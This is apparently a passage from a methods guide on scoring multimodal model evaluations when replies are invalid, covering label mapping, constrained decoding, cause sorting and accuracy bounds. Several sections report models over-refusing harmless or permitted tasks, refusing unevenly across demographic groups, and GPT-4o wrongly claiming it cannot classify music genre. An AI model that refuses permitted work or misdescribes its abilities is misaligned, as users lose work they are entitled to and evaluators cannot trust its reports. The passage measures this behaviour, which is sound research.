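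They chose the encoder for each model using the test images themselves, based on accuracy when no list of labels was given. This may make the mapped results slightly too favourable. Choosing the encoder on separate images would avoid the problem.

### Scoring answers given without a list

When a prompt contains no list, the evaluator can compare the answer directly with the correct label, without first turning it into a label. Conti and colleagues did this for 13 multimodal models on ten image collections, using text inclusion, a judge model and two measures of similarity.

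The judge, Llama 3.2 3B, returns 1 if it classifies the answer as matching the correct label and 0 otherwise. Semantic similarity compares the embedding of the whole answer with that of the label. This penalises long answers, since "a photo of an elephant in the room" is further from "animal" than "elephant" is. Concept similarity therefore splits the answer into parts and uses the part closest to the label.

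These measures can rank the same model very differently. On collections that require exact car models or aircraft variants, LLaVA-OneVision 7B had the highest judge score of the 13 models, at 76.7%, but the lowest concept similarity, at 32.4 out of 100, and a text inclusion score of 0.0%. This is probably because it gave broad answers such as "car", which are true but do not name the exact car model.

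Conti and colleagues found the same conflict in individual replies. For a picture of caprese salad, the judge accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce", although "creamy sauce" had the higher concept similarity. They therefore combined the two measures to separate correct answers that are too general from specific answers that are wrong. They set the cut-off for concept similarity at 0.6, which they acknowledge is arbitrary.

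An answer can also fail all of these measures because it describes something in the picture other than the labeled object. Conti and colleagues used a separate model to tag the contents of each image, then checked the answers marked wrong against the tags. About 30% to 60% of those answers closely matched a tag, depending on the model tested. The tags may contain errors, but this suggests that many of the answers correctly named another object in the image.

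### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents invalid replies instead of repairing them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding program removes the tokens that could not lead to a permitted label and chooses from the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a model that classifies film reviews and can write only "Positive" or "Negative". It cannot reply that a review is mixed, even if that would be the best description.

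The overhead of restricting a model's output to a list depends on the implementation. Kisel and colleagues report that an earlier method for image classifiers was 1,000 times slower than ordinary generation when the list had 1,000 classes, so they preferred nearest-label mapping. Removing forbidden tokens during generation can add far less overhead. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, describes its engineering overhead as close to zero, at least for a short list of software tools.

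Lee's text-only experiment shows that the method can also change which option a model chooses. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee ran the same prompts in English and Korean under three conditions: free generation, generation that stopped after one line, and one-line generation restricted to the ten tool names and "None", which still allowed the models to abstain.

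Compared with free generation, the restricted condition clearly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased it in none. Stopping after one line accounts for some of these changes, so Lee also measured the effect of the restriction alone. For the smallest model in English, adding the restriction to one-line generation raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0%. It also made the model name a tool more often when none was suitable, and correct "None" answers fell from 59.0% to 35.5%.

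Constrained decoding sometimes produced a correct "None" where the model had previously failed. Lee counted 698 such cases, including 545 where the earlier reply contained no readable answer. None of the 698 were cases where the model had already made the right decision and lost credit only because of the scoring rule. A valid "None" under constrained decoding is therefore weak evidence that the model would have abstained when writing freely.

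### Recording the raw invalid-reply rate

To measure instruction following, researchers need to count invalid replies before any lenient matching. Nearest-label mapping would assign a class name to each of GPT-4o's roughly 105 abstentions on ImageNet, and constrained decoding would have prevented the model from writing them. Either method brings the final invalid-reply rate to zero without making the model better at following the prompt.

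Nearest-label mapping can also make accuracy misleading. Suppose a researcher applied it to the 100 invented speech replies, eight of which were abstentions. If the encoder placed all eight closest to "neutral" and two of those speakers really were neutral, the researcher would count two abstentions as correct answers and the other six as errors, indistinguishable from real misjudgements.

A researcher who uses mapping or a judge can avoid this by saving the original text and recording how each label was obtained. *StemBind*, for example, gives a separate status to answers found by its fallback rule. The report can then give the invalid-reply rate under a stated strict rule and the number of replies that each later method converted into labels. A strict rule will still count some clear answers as invalid, so the original replies should remain available for checking.

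Constrained decoding produces no free-form reply to inspect, so the only way to learn how often a model would have answered outside the list is to run it again on the same prompts without the constraint, as Lee did.

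## Finding out why a model gave no usable label

A raw invalid-reply rate counts both server errors and answers outside the allowed labels, such as "melancholy". Only the latter are failures to follow an instruction the model received, so an evaluator has to find out why each reply contained no usable label before using the rate to measure instruction following.

An evaluator often can't tell from the text of a reply why the model gave no usable label. Many model interfaces also return an error code when a request fails, and a stop reason, which records whether the model finished its reply or reached the length limit. Some report that a filter blocked the content. An evaluator who saves these details can later sort the invalid replies by cause without rerunning the test.

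### A sorting procedure

The table gives one workable order. The evaluator assigns each invalid reply to the first row that fits.

| Cause | What to look for | Is it a failure to follow instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or filtered request | An error code, a timeout or a filter's flag | No |
| Cut-off output | The reply reaches the length limit before giving an answer | Not by itself |
| Broken format | A person can see which label the model chose, but the reply lacks the required form | Yes, if the prompt stated the form |
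| Several answers or a hedge | "Sad or angry" | Yes |
| Stated inability to see or hear | "I cannot process audio" | Unclear without further tests |
| Refusal | The model gives a reason of policy or safety | Count it separately |
| Out-of-set answer | "Melancholy" | Yes, if the list contained a correct label |

The technical causes come first because they can be mistaken for the others. If a model reaches its token limit partway through its reasoning, it may have mentioned both "sad" and "angry", and without the stop reason the response looks like a hedge.

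Refusals need a separate count because a model that refuses to choose a label may be following a safety rule that its developer trained it to put above the user's instructions.

Some replies fit none of the rows. An off-topic reply, such as a remark about the weather, is a failure to follow instructions. An empty reply with no error code or stop reason should stay classified as unexplained.

The invented test of 100 recordings had 25 invalid replies. Ten were out-of-set answers and four were irrelevant, so the model failed to follow instructions in at least 14 replies. To classify the rest, the evaluator would need to run further tests on the eight abstentions and check the logs for the three empty replies. Until then, the evaluator can only say that the model failed to follow the instruction on 14% to 25% of the recordings.

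### MindTopo's error categories

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar scheme to real replies in *MindTopo*, a benchmark that tests spatial reasoning with puzzles such as mazes, fences and knots. They sampled 35 failures by each of two models on each of 13 tasks, 910 in all, and gave each failure one main cause. Six of their seven categories cover mistakes such as misreading the picture or planning badly. The seventh, instruction following, has five types.

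| Type | Example | Would it be an invalid reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | A sentence where the prompt required a structured answer field | Yes, under a strict parser |
| Multiple, hedged or missing answer | "A or C" | Yes |
| Breach of an output rule | Written-out reasoning where the prompt asked for the answer alone | Depends on the parser |
| Reasoning and answer disagree | The model counts three holes, then enters 4 | No |
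| Cut-off output | The model is still reasoning when it reaches the length limit | Yes |

The first three types are failures to follow instructions in the ordinary sense. The fourth is more doubtful, because a model that counts three holes and enters 4 has still given one answer in the required form, which a parser can read. Its mistake is that the answer doesn't match its reasoning, so it seems better to count this case as a wrong answer.

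Ge and colleagues include cut-off replies even though the model "is trying to comply". This is defensible, since the model didn't deliver an answer. But the evaluator sets the length limit, and if the prompt doesn't state it, the model can't adjust its reply to fit. In that case it is better to count cut-off replies separately, and the evaluator should try again with a higher limit.

Counting cut-off replies as instruction-following errors substantially affects the results here. On the eight tasks that ask a question about a picture, instruction-following errors made up 21.1% of the sampled failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46.4% for InternVL3.5-241B. Most of InternVL's were cut-off replies. On Untangle, a task in which the model moves plugs around a board until no ropes cross, these errors made up 41 of the two models' 70 sampled failures (58.6%). Excluding InternVL's 35 cut-off replies would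 leave six.

The scheme has no category for failed requests, stated inability or refusals. Puzzles about ropes and fences probably give models little reason to refuse, but a test about people's voices or faces would need those categories. Ge and colleagues check causes in a fixed order and record only the first that explains a failure. A reply with both a misread picture and a broken format is therefore counted in only one category, so the percentages don't show how often each problem occurred.

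### Technical causes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, asked vision-language models to judge whether a simulated agent had completed its task in a small grid world. They tracked invalid outputs separately from failures in running the test. The invented figures below, for 1,000 replies, show why such distinctions matter. An API error is a failure in the interface that carries requests to the model.

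| Outcome | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Readable under the strict rule | 620 | 62% |
| Recoverable | 190 | 19% |
| Unparsable | 80 | 8% |
| Truncated | 50 | 5% |
| API error | 60 | 6% |

The invalid-reply rate depends on which of these replies the evaluator counts as invalid. If everything outside the first row is invalid, the rate is 38%. If the evaluator accepts the recoverable replies, it falls to 19%. Leaving out the API errors and truncated replies as well gives 80 out of 890, or about 9%. To measure how often the models broke the format, an evaluator would need to count both the recoverable and the unparsable replies, but could ignore the API errors.

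A technical fault can also be the main reason for a low score. Suppose a model judges 45% of the items correctly, but a fault in the test software leaves only one reply in five readable. If unreadable replies score zero, the model scores about 9%. Fixing the fault would raise the score to 45% without changing the model's judgement.

A filter can also stop a request before the model answers it, or block the answer afterwards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces and open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so only the proprietary group's refusals could have come from a filter. Evaluators should remove filter refusals before comparing how well the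 two groups follow instructions.

### Empty replies, disclaimers and explicit refusals

Even when a request goes through, "refusal" can cover several kinds of reply. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave six vision-language models pictures of people with open-ended prompts, including "Describe this person" and "What kind of personality might this person have?" Four of the models almost always answered. Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision often did not, and the table shows what they did instead, as a share of all their replies.

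| Model | Empty reply | Safety disclaimer | Explicit decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 8.3% | 21.6% | 10.4% | 40.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7.4% | 12.8% | 37.2% | 57.4% |

A safety disclaimer is a general statement about not judging people by their appearance that doesn't answer the question. In an explicit decline, the model says it cannot or will not describe the person. Only the disclaimers are clearly refusals in the strict sense, because they give a policy reason. "I cannot describe this person" could express a rule or an inability, and an empty reply gives no reason. Without the empty replies, the totals would be 32.0% and 50.0%.

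The rates also differed between demographic groups.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

The other four models had rates of at most 2.2% for every group. Declining to guess someone's personality from a photograph is sensible, but that doesn't justify declining more often for one group than for another. Liao and colleagues found that the gaps persisted when the prompts asked only about appearance or setting.

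Each percentage is based on 1,000 replies but only ten computer-generated pictures, so the choice of pictures may explain some of the difference. A repeat with ten real photographs per group also showed a gap for both models. Both are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Still, they show that a refusal rate can depend on who appears in the test images, even when the prompts are identical.

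### When the model declines a task it can do

Abstentions can reduce a score to almost zero. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o's voice mode three two-choice tasks on detecting faked audio. It scored 1.57%, 0% and 0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it declined almost every request. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model to block requests to detect deepfakes, although OpenAI's published restrictions did not appear to cover these tasks.

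Refusals, meaning any replies that declined the task, were counted in two ways. One method searched for words such as "sorry" and "apologize". The other used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether the reply was a refusal.

| Test | Samples | String match | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, multiple-choice questions about audio | 10,000 | 0.76% | 1.38% |
| CMM, yes-or-no questions about whether a sound is present | 400 | 1% | 1% |

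On MMAU the judge found 138 refusals and the string match found 76. Neither method was always the better one. The judge mistook some correct translations of song lyrics for refusals, while the string match missed cases in which GPT-4o transcribed the lyrics when it should have rated the singing. (Under the sorting procedure above, those transcriptions would be irrelevant replies.)

GPT-4o rarely declined on these two tests by either count, so its near-total abstention on the faked-audio tasks came from something about those tasks rather than a general inability to choose from listed answers.

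The reason a model gives for declining may also be wrong. One GPT-4o reply was that it "can't analyze or classify the musical genre of audio files". But GPT-4o had the best score of the compared models on two music-genre tasks, so it would have been a mistake to record this reply as a true inability.

GPT-4o sometimes declined one task far more often than a similar one. Two tasks asked whether clips came from the same speaker, and it tended to decline one and answer the other. When it had to classify a speaker's distance from the microphone, it chose an answer for only about 10% of the samples. It declined much less often when a different task let it estimate a distance freely, and often gave a range such as 1.5 to 2 metres.

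Lin and colleagues suspect that instruction wording or audio quality contributes. These comparisons can't show whether either does, because the tasks differed in several ways at once.

### Changing one line of the prompt

In a paired test, the evaluator keeps the image and the question fixed, changes only one line of the prompt or one other input, and compares the two replies to each item. The important numbers are how many items switch from an answer to an abstention and how many switch the other way.

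In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) compared a default prompt with a cautious one on 2,000 image-question pairs from each of three datasets. The default prompt asked for a concise answer based on the image. The cautious prompt added a short instruction to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible, and otherwise to reply that the model could not determine the answer. The table shows the abstention rate under the default prompt, then under the cautious one.

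| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% to 32% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0% to 13% | 0% to 3% | 0% to 4% |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7% to 44% | 4% to 40% | 6% to 36% |

Qwen3-VL answered essentially every VQAv2 question under the default prompt, so the 32% it abstained on, about 640 questions, must be ones it had answered before. The pictures and questions were the same, so the added instruction caused the change. But that instruction told the model when to abstain and what sentence to use, so at worst the model applied it too strictly.

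Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the answers were still available inside the models when they abstained. To test this, they measured the average difference between a model's internal activity when it abstained and when it answered, then subtracted that difference from its activity as it responded to the cautious prompt. The next table shows the effect on Qwen3-VL.

| Dataset | Abstentions | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
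|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 32% to 9% | 63% to 81% | 5% to 10% |
| POPE | 56% to 1% | 41% to 68% | 3% to 33% |

On VQAv2, correct answers rose much more than wrong ones, which suggests that the model had often been able to answer correctly but hadn't done so. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, and there wrong answers rose about as much as correct ones. This is much weaker evidence, because guessing would have produced a similar result.

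Some of the POPE abstentions may have been "no" answers, because the study classified any reply containing "not visible" as an abstention. When asked whether there was a car in an image, Qwen3-VL replied "No" to the default prompt and "Not visible" to the cautious one, and the second reply could easily have meant no as well.

### Adding a blank image

A paired test can also change an input and keep the wording the same. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent open-weight models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, first as text alone and then with a plain white image attached. None of the requests mentioned an image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of them without the image and 74.1% with it.

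The overall rates rose by 34.1 percentage points, or about 450 requests, but more requests than that changed. Zhang and colleagues summarise the switches as

log((*a* + 0.5)/(*b* + 0.5)),

where *a* is the number of requests that the model answered without the image and refused with it, and *b* is the number that went the other way. The result is zero if equal numbers switch in each direction, and positive if the image causes more new refusals than new answers. For Qwen3-VL-2B it was 2.47. Together with the overall rates, this implies that about 490 requests switched to refusal and about 40 switched to an answer.

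A model could refuse more because it has become more reluctant in general, or because it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues also used 655 harmful requests. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

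*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

A higher *d*′ means refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means the model refuses more overall. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's *c* fell by 0.73 and its *d*′ fell by 0.34 from 1.53. The model refused more requests of both kinds and became somewhat worse at distinguishing them.

Other models moved in the opposite direction. The study covered 22 settings, counting some models twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The image made ten settings stricter and seven looser, with no clear change in the other five. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the image and only 29.3% with it. A refusal rate from a text-only test therefore may not hold in a test with images.

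In most settings, ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the blank image. The blank image had a clear effect in 15 settings, and neutral filler text of the same length failed to reproduce it in 11 of them. In those 11, the effect seems to come from the presence of an image rather than the added length.

Another experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B supports this. The model refused 45 of 100 harmless requests with or without the image, and another 37 only with the image. When the researchers prevented the positions after the image from using information from it, the model answered 27 of the 37 but only three of the 45.

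These requests had no list of labels, so the study measures refusals, not format errors. The same method would still help with a closed-set prompt. If a model refuses to label a photograph, the evaluator can replace the photograph with a blank image and ask again. A second refusal would suggest that the photograph's content wasn't needed to trigger the first. Changing other parts of the request one at a time can test other causes.

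| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The output limit was too low | Raise the limit | The reply now ends with a label |
| The model didn't receive the recording | Ask it to transcribe the same recording | It cannot transcribe clear speech |
| The topic triggered a refusal | Ask about a neutral feature of the same recording, with another short list | It chooses a label |
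| The label names were unfamiliar | Use more common names with the same meanings | It chooses a label |

Models don't always give identical replies to identical requests, so some replies will switch even if nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues found small differences between runs even with settings meant to make replies repeatable. An evaluator should therefore run the original prompt twice and count the switches before attributing any to the change.

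Failed requests can also create false switches. Zhang and colleagues left a request out of the paired comparison when either reply had no verdict, for instance because of a timeout. However, they counted nine empty replies from GLM-4.6V-Flash as refusals. That is a small number here, but the same rule could seriously distort a test where a model often returns nothing.

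## Computing accuracy when some replies are invalid

An evaluator who knows why some replies are invalid still has to decide how to count them when computing accuracy. Counting them as wrong gives strict accuracy, and leaving them out gives accuracy on valid replies. The choice can change which model scores higher.

### How the two figures are related

Suppose a model receives *N* items, gives a valid reply to *V* of them and is correct on *C*. Strict accuracy is *C*/*N* and accuracy on valid replies is *C*/*V*. Since

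*C*/*N* = (*V*/*N*) × (*C*/*V*),

and *V*/*N* is one minus the invalid-reply rate,

strict accuracy = (1 − invalid-reply rate) × accuracy on valid replies.

For the invented test of 100 recordings, this gives 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Readers can calculate any one of the three figures from the other two, which helps because many papers publish only two.

The identity holds only if no invalid reply is scored as correct. The corrected ImageNet labels from Kisel and colleagues break this condition, because every reply is scored as correct when an image contains no listed class. Qwen3-VL received credit for 325 out-of-set answers this way. The calculations below use the original labels, which assign a listed class to every image, so an out-of-set answer is always wrong.

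### A ranking that reverses

The first two columns of figures come from Kisel and colleagues' test with 1,000 class names in the prompt, and the other two are calculated from them. The highest possible accuracy is what the model would score if all its invalid replies had been correct, so it equals strict accuracy plus the invalid-reply rate.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Invalid replies | Accuracy on valid replies | Highest possible accuracy |
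|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.40% | 5.3% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 0.9% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86% | 10.5% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40% | 26.8% | 59.3% | 70.2% |

InternVL3.5 leads Qwen3-VL by 0.28 percentage points in strict accuracy, or about 88 of the 31,250 images, which is practically a tie. But Qwen3-VL leads by 6.7 points in accuracy on valid replies.

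Strict accuracy is the right measure when the labels feed into a program that discards anything outside the list, and by that measure the two models are about equally useful. To compare how well the models recognise objects, the evaluator needs to know how Qwen3-VL would have done on the other 10.5% of images if it had kept to the list.

If LLaVA-OneVision had given a valid reply for every image, it would have scored between 43.4%, with all the missing replies wrong, and 70.2%, with all of them right. The test can't show where in that range the score would have fallen. The 59.3% figure assumes the model would have been right as often on the images without valid replies as on the others.

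Sometimes the limits settle a comparison. GPT-4o's strict accuracy is above the highest possible accuracy of the other three models, so it ranks first whatever we assume about the missing answers. The ranges for InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL overlap, but Qwen3-VL would exceed InternVL3.5's highest possible accuracy if only 11% of its own missing answers were right.

Nearest-label mapping gives a rough idea of whether Qwen3-VL would get 11% of its out-of-set answers right. The mapping raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 66.74% and InternVL3.5's to 64.31%, so about 27% of Qwen3-VL's out-of-set answers mapped to the correct label. Qwen3-VL therefore probably recognises more of the images than InternVL3.5, but its lead may be closer to 2 points than to 7.

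### Why accuracy on valid replies can mislead

If accuracy is computed only on valid replies, models are scored on different items. A model may give invalid replies mostly on hard items, and its score can then rise simply because it answers less often.

This happened to Qwen3-VL in Kisel and colleagues' trial on 625 images, where the only change was the number of images per request.

| Images per request | Correct | Wrong label | Invalid | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on valid replies |
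|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 406 | 191 | 28 | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 401 | 163 | 61 | 64.2% | 71.1% |

With ten images per request, Qwen3-VL got five fewer images right and gave more than twice as many invalid replies, but its accuracy on valid replies rose 3 points. It also gave 28 fewer wrong labels, so the extra invalid replies mostly replaced wrong labels.

In the full test, models also seem to answer outside the list more often on difficult images. GPT-4o did this on 3.4% of the images where annotators confirmed the original label as the only correct one, and on 8.7% of those where they replaced it with a different one. In the second group, a model that recognises the object correctly is usually marked wrong under the original labels. Excluding invalid replies removes a larger share of these images, which makes GPT-4o's accuracy look better.

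One remedy is to compare two models only on items where both gave a valid reply. Suppose we test models A and B on 60 clear recordings and 40 noisy ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recordings | 54 correct, 6 wrong | 54 correct, 6 wrong |
| Noisy recordings | 16 correct, 24 wrong | 4 correct, 6 wrong, 30 invalid |
| Strict accuracy | 70% | 58% |
| Accuracy on valid replies | 70% | 83% |

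When they answer, both models are right on 90% of the clear recordings and 40% of the noisy ones. Strict accuracy makes A look better, while accuracy on valid replies makes B look better. Each would get about 58 right on the 70 recordings that both answered, so comparing them on those recordings correctly shows a tie.

The 70 shared recordings are easier than the full set, so the shared score of 83% overestimates accuracy on all 100. Comparing models on shared recordings also assumes that the ten noisy recordings B answered were typical. If B answered only the ones that were easy for it, the shared recordings would still favour B. If a comparison includes many models, one that rarely gives a valid reply can eliminate most of the test, so it is better to compare models in pairs.

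### How three benchmarks treat missing answers

Some of the conclusions Verma and colleagues drew from their six tests of chart reading depend on how invalid replies are counted. GPT-4V had the highest strict accuracy on all six. When only valid replies were counted, Pix2Struct, a model with 0.3 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy on CALVI, a test that includes misleading charts.

Including invalid replies also widened the gap between GPT-4V and people. On a set of questions from the ChartQA benchmark, GPT-4V was 6 points below human accuracy when only valid replies counted, a gap small enough to be due to chance, and 26 points below when all replies counted.

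Accuracy on valid replies is an upper bound on performance, as Verma and colleagues describe it, only if the model could do no better on the missing items than on the rest. The true upper bound counts every invalid reply as correct, which gives 85% instead of 80% for the 100 invented recordings. LLaVA-1.6 gave a valid reply only 32% of the time, so its true upper and lower bounds are 68 points apart, and we can learn very little from its results about how well it reads charts.

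They also report that leaving out invalid replies raised accuracy by 4.1 points on the numerical tests and 12 points on the multiple-choice ones. But they describe the multiple-choice gain as the smaller of the two, so they may have swapped the figures.

*Hour Video* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) leaves unanswered questions out of the accuracy score. The benchmark has 12,976 five-option questions on 500 videos, each lasting 20 minutes to two hours. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10,842 of the questions, and for 55 videos it answered none. The paper reports a refusal rate of 16.45% and mentions content filters and privacy as possible reasons. The model's headline accuracy of 37.3% covers only the questions it answered.

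| Treatment of the unanswered questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left out | 37.3% |
| All wrong | about 31.2% |
| Right one time in five, as by guessing | about 34.5% |
| All right | about 47.6% |

The best competing system, which used GPT-4 to answer from written captions of the video, scored 25.7% and left only 0.13% of the questions unanswered. Gemini was ahead of it however unanswered questions are counted, but counting them as wrong cuts its lead from 11.6 points to about 5.5. Even Gemini's highest possible accuracy was far below the 85.0% that human experts scored on a sample of 213 questions.

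In *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues (2025) counted GPT-4o's empty replies as wrong answers. They collected 2,900 short videos in which a person asks an open-ended question about what the camera shows, such as how many times they clapped. GPT-4o returned an empty reply to 76 of the questions, with a notice that the question broke a usage policy. Pourreza and colleagues think the policy check was mistaken, since reviewers had already screened the videos.

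Scoring the 76 questions GPT-4o didn't answer as wrong makes sense for a user who asked a harmless question and got nothing back. But it lowers GPT-4o's score for a reason that has little to do with understanding video. GPT-4o scored 58.76% on all the questions, behind Qwen3-VL-8B's 60.07%. On the 2,824 it answered, its accuracy was about 60.3%, level with Qwen3-VL-8B.

The choice of judge model matters more here. Qwen3-8B was the judge for the scores above. When Llama 3 8B judged the same answers, GPT-4o scored 66.38% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 64.69%, so GPT-4o was ahead even with its refusals counted as wrong.

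### An F1 score that ignores some invalid replies

*WorldPhy* treats invalid replies differently in its two main measures. Each reply contains seven yes-or-no judgments about one generated video of a robot, such as whether objects pass through each other. If the scoring program can't read a reply, all seven judgments are invalid. Accuracy counts them all as wrong, but the F1 score counts only some of them:

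F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN* + *u*₁).

Here *TP* is the number of videos that meet a criterion and that the model passes, *FP* is the number that violate it but that the model passes, and *FN* is the number that meet it but that the model fails. The last term, *u*₁, is the number of invalid replies about videos that meet the criterion. The formula leaves out invalid replies about videos that violate the criterion.

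Suppose five videos meet a criterion and five violate it. The table shows one model's results before and after some of its replies become unreadable.

| Change | Videos that meet the criterion | Videos that violate it | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 3 wrong | 66.7% | 60% |
| The 3 wrong replies about violations become unreadable | 4 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 3 invalid | 88.9% | 60% |
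| The 2 right replies about violations become unreadable | 4 right, 1 wrong | 3 wrong, 2 invalid | 66.7% | 40% |
| One right reply about a good video becomes unreadable | 3 right, 1 wrong, 1 invalid | 2 right, 3 wrong | 54.5% | 50% |

On videos that violate the criterion, an unreadable reply never lowers F1, and it raises F1 if the model would otherwise have been wrong. A model could benefit from this by accident, for instance if describing a fault makes its reply longer and more likely to break the format. Adding all the invalid replies to the denominator would remove this advantage and keep F1 in the second row at 66.7%.

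*WorldPhy*'s accuracy scores don't have this problem, but they change a lot if unreadable replies are left out. The table shows six of the eight general models in the November 2026 results, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

| Model | Readable replies | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on valid replies | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.67% | 71.10% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
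| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 66.83% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.67% | 61.36% | 62.2% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 57.76% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.67% | 48.10% | 64.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.83% | 6.83% | 53.2% | 94.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks seventh of the eight models by strict accuracy and third by accuracy on valid replies. It would have matched Qwen3.6-27B if 38% of the judgments in its unreadable replies had been correct. Guessing would get about half of them right, so Claude is probably the better judge of the two. Its position relative to GPT-6 Astra is less certain, because Claude would have needed to get 74% of those judgments right to match it.

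These results don't show how well Qwen3.8-27B can judge the videos. Its 53.2% accuracy was calculated from only 77 readable replies out of 600, so its accuracy on all 600 could have been anywhere from 6.8% to 94.0%.

Qwen3.6-27B's replies were all readable, but it scored only slightly better than a program that always answered "yes" would. Human raters judged that the video met the criterion in 790 of the test set's 1,400 ratings, so such a program would have an accuracy of 56.4% and an F1 score of 72.1%, pooled over all the judgments. Qwen3.6-27B scored 57.76% and 72.49%.

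### How much of a low score formatting can explain

An item scores zero under strict accuracy if the reply is invalid or if it is valid but wrong. LLaVA-OneVision scored zero on 56.6% of ImageNet images, with invalid replies on 26.8% and wrong class names on 29.8%. Even if better formatting had made every invalid reply correct, the model would still have been wrong on 29.8% of the images. For InternVL3.5, almost all of the zeros were wrong class names.

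A text-only study by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, lets readers make the same check for 24 language models. They gave each model the medical studies behind a published review and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". An answer outside these five options, or a missing answer field, counted as wrong. They plot each model's accuracy alongside the share of questions to which it gave a valid answer, so the gap between the two is the share of valid but wrong answers.

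Polzak and colleagues' other results make it unlikely that invalid formatting alone explains the low scores. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the medical evidence and with the share of studies that agreed with the review's conclusion. Disagreement among studies makes a question harder, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model break the answer format more often. They also found that the models were overconfident and not sceptical enough of weak evidence, which are faults in reasoning. This evidence is indirect, and an evaluator would have to compare the invalid-reply rates for easy and hard questions to rule out formatting as the cause of the trend.

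### Reporting the figures with intervals

Publishing the number of items, valid replies and correct replies is the simplest way to let readers choose how to treat invalid replies. From these counts, they can calculate the invalid-reply rate, both kinds of accuracy and the bounds.

Each figure also needs an interval for sampling error, because another set of items would have given a somewhat different result. These 95% intervals for the 100 invented recordings use Wilson's method, a standard one for percentages.

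| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 60 of 100, or 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Invalid-reply rate | 25 of 100, or 25% | 18% to 34% |
| Accuracy on valid replies | 60 of 75, or 80% | 70% to 87% |

These intervals do not replace the bounds of 60% and 85% on what the model might have scored with no invalid replies. They shrink as the test gets larger, but the gap between the bounds still equals the invalid-reply rate. With 10,000 recordings and the same percentages, the evaluator would know the strict accuracy to within about one point but would still have a 25-point range for how well the model recognises emotions.

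Real tests are often small enough for sampling error to matter. Polzak and colleagues used 284 questions and reported an accuracy of 62.4% for DeepSeek V3, with an interval from 56.4% to 68.5%.

The invalid-reply rate can also change when the same model sees the same items again. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on their 625 images, at the setting meant to make its replies repeatable, and it averaged 30 out-of-set answers per run, compared with 23 in an earlier single run. In *WorldPhy*, Seed2.1 Pro gave 187 readable replies out of 200 in its first run, 199 in its second and 200 in its third, so an evaluator who stopped after the first run would have reported an invalid-reply rate of 6.5%.

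## Offering the model a way to abstain

An evaluator can prevent some invalid replies by adding an abstention option, such as "unknown" or "none of the above", to the list of permitted answers. Choosing this option counts as a valid reply, so the evaluator must also check whether the model chose it on items where abstaining was correct.

Suppose a researcher adds "unknown" to the four emotion options and plays two models 80 clear recordings and 20 silent ones. The table shows invented results.

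| Model | "Unknown" on silent recordings | "Unknown" on clear recordings | Overall abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 20% |
| B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% |

Both models follow the format every time and abstain on a fifth of the recordings. But model A nearly always abstains when there is no speech, while model B abstains at the same rate with or without speech.

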